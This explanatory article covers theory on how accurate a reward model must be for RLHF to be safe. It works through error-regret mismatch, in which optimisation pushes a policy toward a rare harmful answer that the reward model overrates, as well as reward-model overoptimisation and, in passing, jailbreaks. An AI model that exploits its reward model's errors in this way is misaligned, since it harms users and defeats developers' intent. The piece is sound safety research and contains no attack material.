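# How Accurate a Reward Model Must Be to Guarantee Safe RLHF

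## Reward models, RLHF and the question of tolerable error

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, today mostly language models, towards goals that nobody can write down as a formula. People compare outputs of the system, and developers use those comparisons to fit a reward model, which can score any output. They then train the system to produce outputs that score highly. The reward model is an estimate of the true reward, a function that expresses what the designers or users want. Like any estimate, it is wrong in places, and the safety of the trained system may depend on where the errors are and how large they are.

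Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang, Alessandro Abate and colleagues argue in a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2025 that in most realistic settings the reward model's average error would have to be infeasibly small to guarantee a safe result. They take this as weak evidence that current techniques for aligning AI systems with human wishes are not mature enough for high-stakes use. The evidence is weak because the analysis concerns the worst case, and deep learning often does better than its worst case. The finding may also help to explain jailbreaks, which are prompts that draw out answers a model's developers trained it to refuse.

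A small average error does not guarantee safe RLHF, because it can hide a large error on a rare answer. A reward model might score nearly every answer correctly but give one rare, harmful answer far too high a score. Its average error would stay low, but training for high scores would push the system towards that answer. Fluri and colleagues call this an error-regret mismatch.

### The three steps of RLHF

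Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "Which cleaning products can I mix to get a stronger one?" Answer A warns that bleach gives off toxic gas when it meets ammonia or acids, and suggests a single stronger product instead. Answer B only tells the user to read the labels. Answer C recommends mixing bleach with ammonia.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the classic account of the training recipe, which was used to turn OpenAI's language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The recipe begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which a pretrained model learns to imitate good answers. For InstructGPT, a team of about 40 contractors wrote demonstrations, and the training set held about 13,000 prompts. The tuned model becomes the reference policy, the starting point for the later stages of training. Suppose that on the cleaning question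 it gives answer A with probability 0.50, B with 0.49 and C with 0.01.

In the next stage, reward learning, the model produces several answers to each prompt, and people state which they prefer. The InstructGPT labellers ranked four to nine answers at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Developers then train the reward model to predict these preferences. The reward model is usually a language model whose output layer they have replaced with one that returns a single number.

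The last step is reinforcement learning. The policy produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely, while a penalty keeps it close to the reference policy. The method worked well enough to spread through the industry. Labellers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

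Practice has since grown more complicated. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats RLHF as one part of a longer process that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers of production systems rarely run the pipeline only once and keep updating the preference data and reward models. Fluri and colleagues analyse a single pass, with one data distribution, one reward model and one optimised policy. The difference matters because comparisons of the new policy's answers can add outputs that the old data lacked.

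### From comparisons to scores

Turning comparisons into scores requires an assumption about how preferences arise. RLHF usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, in which each answer has a hidden reward and people choose between answers with some noise. If R(x, a) is the true reward of answer a to prompt x, the probability that a person prefers a to b is

P(a preferred to b | x) = exp R(x, a) / [exp R(x, a) + exp R(x, b)] = σ(R(x, a) − R(x, b)),

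where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Let the true rewards of A, B and C be 4, 3 and 0. People then prefer A to B in 73% of comparisons, B to C in 95% and A to C in 98%. Training adjusts the reward model R̂ to make the average of −ln σ(R̂(preferred) − R̂(rejected)) as small as possible. When a labeller picks A over B, scores of 4 and 3 incur a loss of 0.31; with the two scores swapped the loss is 1.31.

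Only the difference between two rewards enters the formula. Scores of 14, 13 and 10 therefore fit the comparisons as well as 4, 3 and 0, and more comparisons among these three answers could not distinguish the two sets. This ambiguity is harmless for the final policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two rewards whose difference depends only on the prompt produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy under the usual penalised training.

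Scores for different prompts are not on a common scale. If advice on cleaning scores 4 and a poem scores 2, that does not necessarily mean the advice is better. This is partly because developers collect comparisons only between answers to the same prompt, a restriction for which *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) finds no theoretical reason. Without comparisons across prompts, the data provide no basis for comparing their scores. *ResponseRank* (2025) makes this point about datasets that only compare items within one domain.

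### Return, error, regret and divergence

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. In general reinforcement learning, a policy acts many times in a row, and its return is the sum of the rewards it collects, with later rewards given less weight by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, three successive rewards of 1 give a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71.

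Standard RLHF for language models is simpler. The policy produces a whole answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the episode ends. Lambert explains that the answer does not determine the next prompt and that there is normally no discounting, although longer conversations can fit the many-step framework. In this one-step case, expected return is the average reward of the answers, which for the reference policy on the cleaning question is 0.50 × 4 + 0.49 × 3 + 0.01 × 0 = 3.47.

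Normalised regret puts this figure on a scale from the best achievable return to the worst:

regret(π) = (best return − return of π) / (best return − worst return).

A policy that always gives answer A earns 4 and has a regret of 0, while one that always gives C earns 0 and has a regret of 1. The reference policy earns 3.47, so its regret is (4 − 3.47) / 4, or about 0.13. Fluri and colleagues count a policy as safe when its regret is below a chosen limit.

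Their measure of the reward model's quality is its expected error, the average absolute gap between learned and true reward, divided by the range of the true reward:

expected error = average over D of |R̂(x, a) − R(x, a)| / (highest R − lowest R).

The data distribution D is the mix of prompts and answers on which developers train the reward model. Here it is the reference policy's mix of answers A, B and C. The table shows two reward models, a "coarse" one that is slightly wrong on every answer and a "spiked" one that is exact except on answer C.

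| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Probability under D | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Score from the coarse model | 3.8 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Score from the spiked model | 4 | 3 | 5 |

The coarse model's expected error is (0.50 × 0.2 + 0.49 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.8) / 4, about 0.05. The spiked model's expected error is (0.01 × 5) / 4, about 0.013. By this measure, the spiked model is roughly four times as accurate.

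Expected error compares absolute scores, but comparisons reveal only differences. A reward model with scores of 14, 13 and 10 would have an expected error of 2.5 while ranking every answer perfectly. Developers remove some of this ambiguity by fixing a zero point; Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged 0. Fluri and colleagues address the mismatch in theory by showing that expected error places an upper bound on many common training objectives. A dangerous reward model with a tiny expected error therefore also does well on those objectives, and their negative results depend on this. A reward model can also do well on such objectives and still have a large expected error, as the scores of 14, 13 and 10 show.

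The remaining quantity is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained policy π has moved from the reference policy π_ref:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = sum over answers of π(a | x) × ln[π(a | x) / π_ref(a | x)].

It is 0 when the two policies agree. A policy that always gives answer A has a divergence of ln(1 / 0.50) = 0.69, and one that always gives C has ln(1 / 0.01) = 4.61, because moving all the probability onto an answer that the reference policy almost never gave counts as a long way. RLHF subtracts this quantity, multiplied by a weight λ, from the average score and trains the policy to maximise

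average of R̂(x, a) − λ × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Rafailov and colleagues state the exact solution to this objective. The best policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(R̂(x, a) / λ) and rescales the results to sum to 1. With a perfectly accurate reward model and λ = 1, the probability of answer A rises from 0.50 to 0.73 and that of C falls from 0.01 to 0.0003. A weaker penalty lets the policy move further from the reference policy, and at λ = 0.25 the probability of A reaches 0.98.

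### Why test error stops being informative

In most of machine learning, a low test error is a sign that a model will usually be accurate in use. If a classifier that reads handwritten postcodes misreads 1% of a large random sample of envelopes that it never saw in training, the post office can expect it to misread about 1% of next week's envelopes. This inference requires enough data, and the envelopes in the sample and in later use must be drawn independently from the same unchanging distribution. People who send letters don't try to make the classifier misread them.

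RLHF breaks the second condition by design. Developers measure the reward model's error on answers from D, then train a policy to produce answers that score highly. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and training reinforces it in either case. The policy's answers therefore drift away from D, possibly into regions where D had almost no data and the scores are least reliable.

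The two reward models in the table show how much this can matter. With no KL penalty, the best policy according to the coarse model always gives answer A and has regret 0, while the best policy according to the spiked model always gives C and has regret 1. The spiked model therefore leads to the worst available policy, even though its error is a quarter of the coarse model's. Its error was low only because D gave answer C a weight of 1%. When the policy always gives C, the model's expected error on the policy's own answers is 5 / 4 = 1.25, a hundred times what developers measured under D.

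With only three answers, someone would catch this. Roughly 2% of randomly drawn pairs would compare C with a better answer, and a few thousand comparisons would be plenty to correct its score. But language models can produce a huge number of answers to each prompt, and the reference policy gives most of them a tiny probability. The dataset can contain only a tiny fraction of them, so the reward model has to extrapolate to the rest. Whether it extrapolates well is an empirical question, and we can't infer the answer from a low average error under D.

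Developers know about this drift and use the KL penalty to restrain it. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty is meant to keep the policy near the distribution on which the reward model is accurate. Experiments have also shown the danger. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained policies against an imperfect reward model, and the reward that stood in for the true reward first rose and later fell.

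### What the analysis takes for granted

All of this assumes that a true reward exists and that people's comparisons reflect it. The known objections to these assumptions are serious, but Fluri and colleagues set them aside to isolate the problem that optimisation creates.

The comparisons may not fit any set of scores. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of preferences must sum to zero around any loop. They do in the cleaning example, where they are 1 for A over B, 3 for B over C and −4 for C over A. If labellers mostly preferred A to B, B to C and also C to A, the sum would be positive and no single score per answer could reproduce their choices. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that a reward fitting the comparisons exists if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop. It also describes a failure that is harder to notice, in which labellers who habitually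 favour concise answers or familiar formats can produce perfectly consistent comparisons. The fitted reward then absorbs this habit and differs from what the labellers would endorse on reflection.

Even infinite data may not be enough to recover the reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) treats this as a property of how people form preferences, separate from the learning algorithm. The Bradley-Terry model is one guess about how they do so, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends treating it as a local approximation to something more complex.

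A reward model's accuracy also depends on whose preferences it is measured against. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and Ouyang and colleagues said they had fitted the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than to human values more broadly. They also asked labellers to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so the priorities changed even within one project.

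These omissions weaken guarantees of safety more than proofs that a small error can still permit a bad policy. Such a proof can assume that RLHF has a well-defined target and honest comparisons, because it shows that problems arise even under these favourable conditions. A safety guarantee ensures only low regret as measured by R, so if R leaves out something that people care about, a policy can meet the guarantee and still do harm.

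## What counts as a safety guarantee

Developers would like to judge a reward model before they train a policy on it. Fluri and colleagues ask when a low expected error is enough for this. Take a true reward R, an error limit ε and a regret limit L. A data distribution D is safe if the following holds for every reward model R̂ and every policy π. If

- the expected error of R̂ under D is at most ε, and
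- π is optimal for R̂, after the deduction of any penalty such as the KL term,

then

- the normalised regret of π is below L.

Every other data distribution is unsafe, meaning it allows an error-regret mismatch. The definition of safety is demanding because a single reward model within the error limit makes D unsafe if its optimal policy has a regret of L or more, however unlikely training is to produce that model.

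In the cleaning example, suppose the error limit is 0.02, the regret limit is 0.5, and there is no KL penalty. The spiked model has an error of about 0.013, so it is within the error limit, but it leads to a policy that always gives answer C. This is enough to make D unsafe. The coarse model is harmless but exceeds the error limit.

The same D is safe if the error limit is below 0.01. Only a policy that sometimes gives answer C can reach a regret of 0.5, because always giving B has a regret of 0.25. For C to be an optimal choice, the reward model must score it at least as high as A. Overrating C by 4 points does this with the least expected error, which is 0.01 × 4 / 4 = 0.01. Any reward model that meets a limit below 0.01 must therefore score C lower than A. With a limit of exactly 0.01, a reward model can meet the limit with A and C tied, which makes "always C" an optimal policy. Whether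 D is safe therefore depends on the true reward, the two limits and the penalty as well as on D.

An unsafe distribution does not necessarily lead to a bad policy. Fluri and colleagues treat reward learning and policy optimisation as black boxes and make no claim about which reward models are likely, because they think no other assumption is tractable. Whether real training produces the reward models that lead to bad policies is a separate, empirical question.

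*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) uses the same logic in a simpler setting. An agent controls two railway switches, which have four possible settings. People value these at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a collision between two trains. Suppose the agent agrees about the first three but values the collision at 1.0. It passes any test that tolerates disagreement about a quarter of the settings, but it crashes the trains because it values the collision most. With 20 switches there are about a million settings, and a catastrophic agent can pass a test that tolerates disagreement about just one of them.

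Cross and colleagues stress that they have shown only that such agents exist. Estimating how likely they are would require a probability distribution over the values that training might produce. A distribution that favours simple functions is a natural candidate, but the probability it gives to any particular function depends heavily on the formal language used to measure simplicity.

### Four claims about one chatbot

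Suppose a company trains a chatbot to refuse harmful requests. Fluri and colleagues point out that a harmful answer can come in many styles, such as different languages or text with a cat emoji in place of every space. Some of these styles will hardly appear in the reward model's training data.

Suppose the company repeats the whole process 1,000 times with fresh data, and every reward model meets the error limit. The regret limit is 0.1. In 999 runs, the chatbot has a regret of 0.02. In the remaining run, the reward model overrates the emoji style, and the chatbot has a regret of 0.9.

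The worst-case guarantee fails because one reward model within the error limit leads to regret above 0.1. A high-probability guarantee could still hold, because it only requires the chance of regret above 0.1 to be at most some small δ, say 0.01, and the chance here is 0.001. An average-case prediction would put expected regret at 0.999 × 0.02 + 0.001 × 0.9, or about 0.021, so the bad run barely affects it.

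A good test result applies only to the one chatbot that the company releases. If that chatbot gives no harmful answers to 1,000 randomly chosen prompts, its true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a chatbot that receives a million prompts a day would give 3,000 harmful answers a day.

Some RLHF methods have high-probability guarantees. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) builds on Safe RLHF, which trains a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harmfulness. The algorithm holds back some prompts, trains a policy, averages the cost of the policy's answers to the held-back prompts, and adds a margin for sampling error. If the total is within a set limit, the algorithm returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution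 Found". Under standard statistical assumptions, the probability of returning a policy whose expected cost exceeds the limit is at most δ, which the user chooses.

With δ = 0.1, the method returned no unsafe policy in 30 trials on a small language model. This is decent evidence that its failure rate is below 10%, since a method that failed 10% of the time would have no failures in 30 independent trials only about 4% of the time.

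The safety test uses the trained policy's own answers, so it avoids the problem of measuring error on D when the policy then moves away from D. But the scores still come from the learned cost model. If that model rates the emoji style as harmless, the company's chatbot can pass without contradicting the theorem, which concerns learned cost. The guarantee also assumes that prompts in deployment follow the same distribution as in training. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that users who rephrase requests to evade detection can weaken the guarantee.

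*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) gives a different high-probability guarantee, which limits how far the trained policy can fall short of a comparison policy. The guarantee applies only to comparison policies of a certain class that the training data cover.

Test results can support forecasts about much larger deployments. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses 100 to 1,000 test queries to predict the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. Its better method had an average error on a logarithmic scale of about 2.0 with 100 test queries and 1.3 with 1,000, so a typical forecast was wrong by a multiple. A company can learn from such forecasts that a clean test is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, but the forecasts don't apply to the chatbot that the next training run will produce.

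### How an average hides rare disasters

Any of these claims can use normalised regret to measure harm, but return in RLHF is an average over prompts, so regret can be low even when a few answers are very bad. Suppose a chatbot gives the worst possible answer to one prompt in 10,000 and the best possible answer to the rest. If every prompt has the same reward range r, the chatbot falls short of the best return by r / 10,000. The gap between the best and worst returns is r, so its normalised regret is 0.0001. At a million prompts a day, it would give 100 of the worst possible answers.

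A chatbot that always gives answers like B, the bland but harmless one in the cleaning example, has a regret of 0.25. Normalised regret therefore makes it look 2,500 times worse than a chatbot whose answers occasionally poison someone.

This makes it hard to choose L. With L = 0.05, a guarantee would allow the worst possible answer to almost 5% of prompts. To rule out the chatbot that fails on one prompt in 10,000, L has to be 0.0001 or lower. But a limit that low also rules out a chatbot whose answers are all 1% short of the best, which few people would call dangerous. Setting L low enough to rule out rare disasters therefore also requires near-perfect answers to ordinary prompts, and lowering L can only make the requirement on the reward model stricter.

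One response is to give severe harms more weight in the true reward. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous, and that rewards run from −999 to 1 on dangerous prompts and from 0 to 1 on the rest. A chatbot that fails only on the dangerous prompts then has a regret of about 0.09, so a reasonable limit on regret could rule it out.

However, this creates two problems. The reward model would have to learn how harms compare across prompts, which it cannot learn from comparisons between answers to the same prompt. A limit on the expected error also becomes looser, because the expected error is the average error divided by the full range of the true reward, which is now 1,000. A limit of 0.01 would allow an average error of 10 points, ten times the reward range of an ordinary prompt.

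Another response is to measure the tail directly with conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst fraction α of cases. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) applies CVaR to simulated navigation and locomotion tasks and finds substantial violations in the tail among policies trained to limit average cost. For the chatbot that fails on one prompt in 10,000, average regret is only 0.01 over the worst 1% of prompts, but 1 over the worst 0.01%. CVaR therefore exposes such failures clearly only if α is about as small as the failure rate.

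The mismatch can be even larger in control theory. *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal* (2026) studies controllers that must keep a system stable without knowing exactly how it behaves. One controller's regret grows very slowly, but the system's worst-case deviation from its target has no upper bound. The controller with the smallest worst-case deviation has regret that grows in proportion to time. Regret here accumulates over a long run, while a chatbot's regret covers one step, but in both cases ranking options by regret can put the more dangerous one first.

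### Suboptimal or harmful

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) raises a different objection, that a policy can have high regret and still do good, because regret measures the distance from the best achievable return. As an example of such a measure, the paper cites the normalised regret that Fluri and colleagues use.

Suppose the best return is 100, the worst is 0, and an AI system earns 50, so its regret is 0.5. Deploying the system is a large improvement if the return would be 20 without it and does a lot of damage if the return would be 90 without it, but the regret is the same in both cases.

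Marklund and colleagues also object to using the worst return as a reference point, because it represents a capable agent that is trying to do harm. The usual concern about misaligned AI is that it does harm while pursuing something else, much as people clear a rainforest without intending to hurt the animals. Using the worst return can also make a disaster look small. If a malicious agent could push the return down to −1,000 instead of 0, a system that reduced the return from 90 to 10 would have a regret of (100 − 10) / 1,100, or about 0.08.

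They propose two other reference points. *Baseline value* is the expected return if nobody deploys the agent. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), an earlier paper by the same researchers, describes a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. In that example, the corresponding value is what the grid provides under existing human management. An agent that does nothing preserves this value, and one that acts at random is unlikely to destroy much of it, because it would struggle even to get a code change accepted.

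*Orthogonal value* is the expected return of a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. Formally, it comes from the probability distribution over sequences of states that takes the shortest program to describe, drawn independently of the true reward. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a designer who has spent a long time building a city in the computer game Minecraft. A very short program could fill the map with random blocks or with air. The designer would regard either as a catastrophe, because it would wipe out the city. But random blocks would almost never form the city the designer would hate most, so the result is still far better than the worst case.

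Performance V is then η-catastrophic, for a number η between 0 and 1, if

V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value.

η measures how much of the drop from the baseline to the orthogonal value has taken place. A robot that knocks over a vase does harm because it leaves people slightly below the baseline, but its η is tiny.

Their numerical example is a 48-by-48 grid that wraps around at the edges. Rewards are high near one randomly placed square and low near another. Past human activity has brought the state close to the good square, and without an agent it tends to move closer. With a discount factor of 0.9, remaining in the starting state would be worth about 4.1, and later improvements add about 3.7, for a baseline value of about 7.8. Orthogonal value is 0, because a path that ignores the locations of the two squares on average gains as much from the good one as it loses from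 the bad one. An agent with an expected return of 7 does harm but is only about 0.1-catastrophic, while one with an expected return of 3.9 is 0.5-catastrophic.

The definition is meaningful only when baseline value exceeds orthogonal value, which Marklund and colleagues expect in realistic cases but do not prove in general. Which program is shortest depends on the programming language, and they argue only informally that common languages would give similar results.

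More importantly for chatbots, baseline and orthogonal values are also averages. A chatbot that gives one disastrous answer in 10,000 could comfortably beat the baseline if its other answers are useful enough. Because the bottom of the scale is the loss of nearly everything people have built, advice that poisons one household would count for little, much like the broken vase.

### What a regret bound can say about harm

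The objection leaves the mathematics of regret bounds intact, but it affects how to choose L. A regret below L means that the return is higher than

best return − L × (best return − worst return).

If L is no larger than the baseline's regret, a policy that meets the limit must beat the baseline. When the best return is 100 and the worst is 0, this guarantee requires L to be at most 0.1 for a baseline of 90, or at most 0.8 for a baseline of 20. If the baseline is 90 and the orthogonal value is 10, a limit of 0.5 is enough to exclude 0.5-catastrophic performance. A regret bound can therefore protect against harm, provided that someone can estimate where the baseline lies between the best and worst returns, which is hard to do for a general-purpose chatbot.

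The objection matters more for claims that a distribution is unsafe. If D is unsafe with L = 0.05, some reward model within the error limit leads to a policy that falls at least 5% short of the best, but that policy might still be very useful. If D is unsafe with L = 0.99, the policy is close to the worst available, which is harmful unless even the worst policy beats the baseline. The objection does not refute the negative results of Fluri and colleagues, because those results also cover values of L this high, as long as sufficiently bad answers exist and are rare enough in the data.

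A regret bound can be more informative about harm if the objective measures harm separately. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a weighted measure of harm from the ordinary outcome and derives a high-probability bound on excess harm from its bound on regret. The derivation needs an extra assumption about how often the best action is hard to distinguish from the alternatives.

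A bound stated against the baseline would show directly that deployment leaves people no worse off on average, without any estimate of the best or worst return. One theorem by Fluri and colleagues comes close by setting L equal to the regret of the reference policy. In the cleaning example, the trained policy would then have to earn more than 3.47. But the reference policy is itself a chatbot, and if it does harm, a trained policy can improve on it and still do harm.

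A system can also do no worse than a baseline and still be nearly useless. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) notes that conservative reinforcement learning keeps performance close to a baseline but can let regret against the best policy grow in proportion to time. A chatbot that refused every request might satisfy a baseline bound, since its users would be about as well off as they were without it.

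A trained policy can have a lower average cost than the reference policy and still give a disastrous answer to one prompt in 10,000. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) addresses this with a stricter comparison, first-order stochastic dominance, which requires the trained policy to be no more likely than the reference policy to exceed any given level of cost. If the reference policy gave the worst possible answer to one prompt in 20,000, a trained policy that did so for one in 10,000 would fail, however good its other answers were. The comparison still requires a cost for every answer, and if a learned cost model assigns it, as in Safe RLHF, a harmful answer that the model scores as harmless will not count against the policy.

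## How small the error has to be

Fluri and colleagues begin with a positive result. Suppose the data distribution D gives a probability above 0 to every pair of a situation and an action, which for a chatbot means every pair of a prompt and an answer. Then for any regret limit above 0, a small enough error limit makes D safe.

This holds because a reward model can have a large error on one pair and still have a small expected error only if that pair is rare. As the limit on expected error falls, the largest possible error shrinks even on the rarest pair, so the reward model has to approach the true reward everywhere. Eventually the two are so close that every policy optimal for the reward model is also optimal for the true reward.

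In the cleaning example without a KL penalty, an error limit below 0.01 forces the reward model to score C lower than A. It also prevents the model from scoring B as high as A, which would take an expected error of at least 0.12. The optimised policy therefore always gives answer A and has a regret of 0.

The result fails if any pair has a probability of zero. If D never contained answer C, a reward model could give C a score of 1,000 and still have an expected error of 0. Language models normally give some probability to every possible string of tokens (words or pieces of words), so this problem usually doesn't arise with data from the reference policy, but it would if the sampling method discarded unlikely tokens.

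### The bound and its factors

Fluri and colleagues also calculate an error limit that is small enough. D is safe if

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of return / range of reward) × (smallest probability in D) × L.

The permitted error is proportional to the regret limit L, so halving L also halves the permitted error. It is also proportional to the smallest probability in D, because an error on the rarest pair adds the least to the average.

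The other factors describe how rewards add up to returns. The range of reward is the gap between the highest and lowest reward for a single action, and the range of return is the gap between the best and worst policies. With a discount factor γ, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. The range of return is therefore at most 1/(1 − γ) times the range of reward. This means that the range factor,

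(1 − γ) × range of return / range of reward,

lies between 0 and 1. It equals 1 if one policy can earn the highest reward at every step and another can earn the lowest.

With a single prompt and a single answer, γ is 0, and the range factor is 1 if every prompt has the same range of reward. It can be much smaller if some prompts have a wider range than others. The chatbot whose rewards run from −999 to 1 on one prompt in 10,000 and from 0 to 1 on the rest has a range of reward of 1,000. Its range of return is only about 1.1 because the dangerous prompts are so rare, so its range factor is about 0.0011. Giving severe harms more weight made a fixed limit on expected error looser, and the bound compensates by requiring an error about 900 times smaller than it would with a range factor of 1.

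### Deriving the bound

A short argument gives almost the same bound. Its steps are standard in reinforcement learning theory, but the argument does not come from Fluri and colleagues.

Let the total error be the sum of |R̂ − R| over all pairs, and let m be the smallest probability in D. The expected error weights each pair by its probability, which is at least m. Therefore

total error ≤ ε × range of reward / m.

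For the spiked model in the cleaning example, the right-hand side is 0.0125 × 4 / 0.01 = 5. The total error is also 5, because the model's only error is on the rarest answer.

Now let π be the policy that is optimal for the reward model and π\* the policy that is optimal for the true reward. Write J for a policy's true return and Ĵ for its return according to the reward model. The amount by which π falls short of the best true return is

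J(π\*) − J(π) = [J(π\*) − Ĵ(π\*)] + [Ĵ(π\*) − Ĵ(π)] + [Ĵ(π) − J(π)].

The middle bracket cannot be positive, because no policy has a higher learned return than π. Leaving it out therefore never makes the right-hand side smaller. For the spiked model, the three brackets are 0, −1 and 5, which add up to 4, the true difference between answers A and C.

The other two brackets measure how much the reward model underrates π\* and overrates π. A policy's return is the sum, over all pairs, of the reward for the pair times the number of visits to it, with later visits discounted. The two brackets therefore add up to

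sum over pairs of (visits by π − visits by π\*) × (R̂ − R).

A policy that was always at the same pair would make 1/(1 − γ) discounted visits to it, and no policy can make more. The numbers of visits by π and π\* therefore differ by at most 1/(1 − γ) for any pair, which gives

shortfall ≤ total error / (1 − γ) ≤ ε × range of reward / [m × (1 − γ)].

Dividing the shortfall by the range of return gives the normalised regret, which is below L if

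ε < (1 − γ) × (range of return / range of reward) × m × L.

This is the earlier bound with a constant of 1 instead of 1/√2, so it allows an error about 41% larger. Fluri and colleagues show that their bound is tight up to a factor of √2, which fits this result. The cleaning example confirms that the constant cannot exceed 1 in general. With L = 1, the formula allows any error below 0.01, and at exactly 0.01 a reward model can make "always C" optimal.

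*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) provides an independent check for the one-step case. It derives the largest possible shortfall for one prompt, given the learned scores and a limit on the total error. For a policy that always gives the top-scoring answer, this is the total error minus the gap between the two highest scores, or 0 if the gap is larger, so the shortfall can never exceed the total error. The spiked model has a total error of 5 and scores C one point above A, so its largest possible shortfall is 4, which is also its actual shortfall.

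### From 1,000 answers to 10^470

Suppose there is one prompt with 1,000 possible answers, all equally likely under D, and the regret limit is 0.1. The range factor is 1, so Fluri and colleagues' bound requires

ε < 0.71 × 0.001 × 0.1 ≈ 0.00007.

If rewards run from 0 to 10, the average error has to be below 0.0007 points.

The requirement is this strict because the errors on all 1,000 answers must add up to less than 7% of the reward range. A reward model that overrates one answer by 7% of the range reaches this limit even if it scores the other 999 perfectly. With a million equally likely answers, the limit on the total error would be the same, so the average error allowed per answer would be 1,000 times smaller.

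Equal coverage, where each of the N answers has probability 1/N, is the most favourable case. Any other distribution gives at least one answer a lower probability.

Wang and colleagues call the set of complete responses "astronomically large but conceptually finite", because a fixed vocabulary and a maximum length allow only finitely many strings. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^100, or about 10^470, possible 100-token responses. Even if D covered them all equally, the error would have to be below about 10^−471.

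The usual 64-bit number format cannot represent a positive number anywhere near that small. Rounding the scores would exceed the limit even if the reward model were otherwise perfect. A real reference policy also spreads its probability very unevenly. If its least likely answer consisted of 100 tokens that each had a probability of one in a million, the smallest probability would be 10^−600 and the permitted error would be about 7 × 10^−602.

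Fluri and colleagues conclude that the dependence on the smallest probability makes the guarantee rather useless in practice. In theory, developers could keep training the reward model until its error was low enough, but this might take too long to be feasible. They would also have to measure an error that small.

### Average error and largest error

The bound rules out rounding errors, which are not dangerous in themselves, because an average error of the same size could also come from one enormous error on a very rare answer. A limit on the largest error would exclude that possibility.

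*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) analyses planning with an imperfect model of the environment. It uses the same decomposition into three brackets and also drops the middle one. If only the model's rewards are wrong, by at most e in any situation, then the model's estimate of any given policy's return is wrong by at most e/(1 − γ), and the true return of the policy that is optimal for the model is at most 2e/(1 − γ) below the best possible.

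In the one-step case, if every score is off by at most 4% of the reward range, the regret is therefore at most 0.08, whether there are 1,000 possible answers or 10^470. If all 1,000 scores in the previous example were off by 4% of the range, the expected error would be 0.04, more than 500 times Fluri and colleagues' limit, but the regret would still be below 0.1. But developers cannot find the largest error by averaging over a sample from D.

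The smallest probability therefore determines how large an error the average can hide. An earlier paper, *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020), uses a similar quantity. It proposes a distance between reward functions that ignores differences in scale and certain other differences that never affect which policy is optimal, and proves that the regret is at most proportional to this distance times a coverage constant K. K must be large enough that no transition (a step from one state to another through some action) is more than K times as likely under either reward function's optimal policy as it is in the data.

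If the data cover every transition equally, Gleave and colleagues guarantee only that K is at most the number of states squared times the number of actions. With 100 states and 10 actions, that is 100,000. They recommend covering plausible transitions broadly and note that leaving out impossible or unlikely ones tightens the bound. But developers would need to know which transitions the optimised policy will make, and finding that policy is often intractable.

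Offline reinforcement learning, which trains policies on a fixed dataset, uses a similar measure called the *concentrability coefficient*. It compares how often a policy visits each pair with how often the pair occurs in the data. For one prompt, the policy that always gives the rarest answer has a coefficient of 1/m, so a guarantee that covers every possible policy must allow for a coefficient at least this large. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of offline reinforcement learning, explains that uniform data can cover every policy, but the coefficient then depends on the number of states and leads to "an enormous data requirement".

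Many results therefore require good coverage only of the best policy. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that these guarantees also weaken or become vacuous when coverage is poor, and that nobody can compute the coefficient exactly from data because it depends on the unknown optimal policy.

Good coverage of the best policy also doesn't guarantee that a policy that simply maximises the learned reward is safe. In the cleaning example, D gives the best answer, A, a probability of 0.50, so the coefficient for the best policy is only 2. Maximising the spiked model's reward still produces a policy that always gives C, which the data cover badly.

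### When a larger error is still safe

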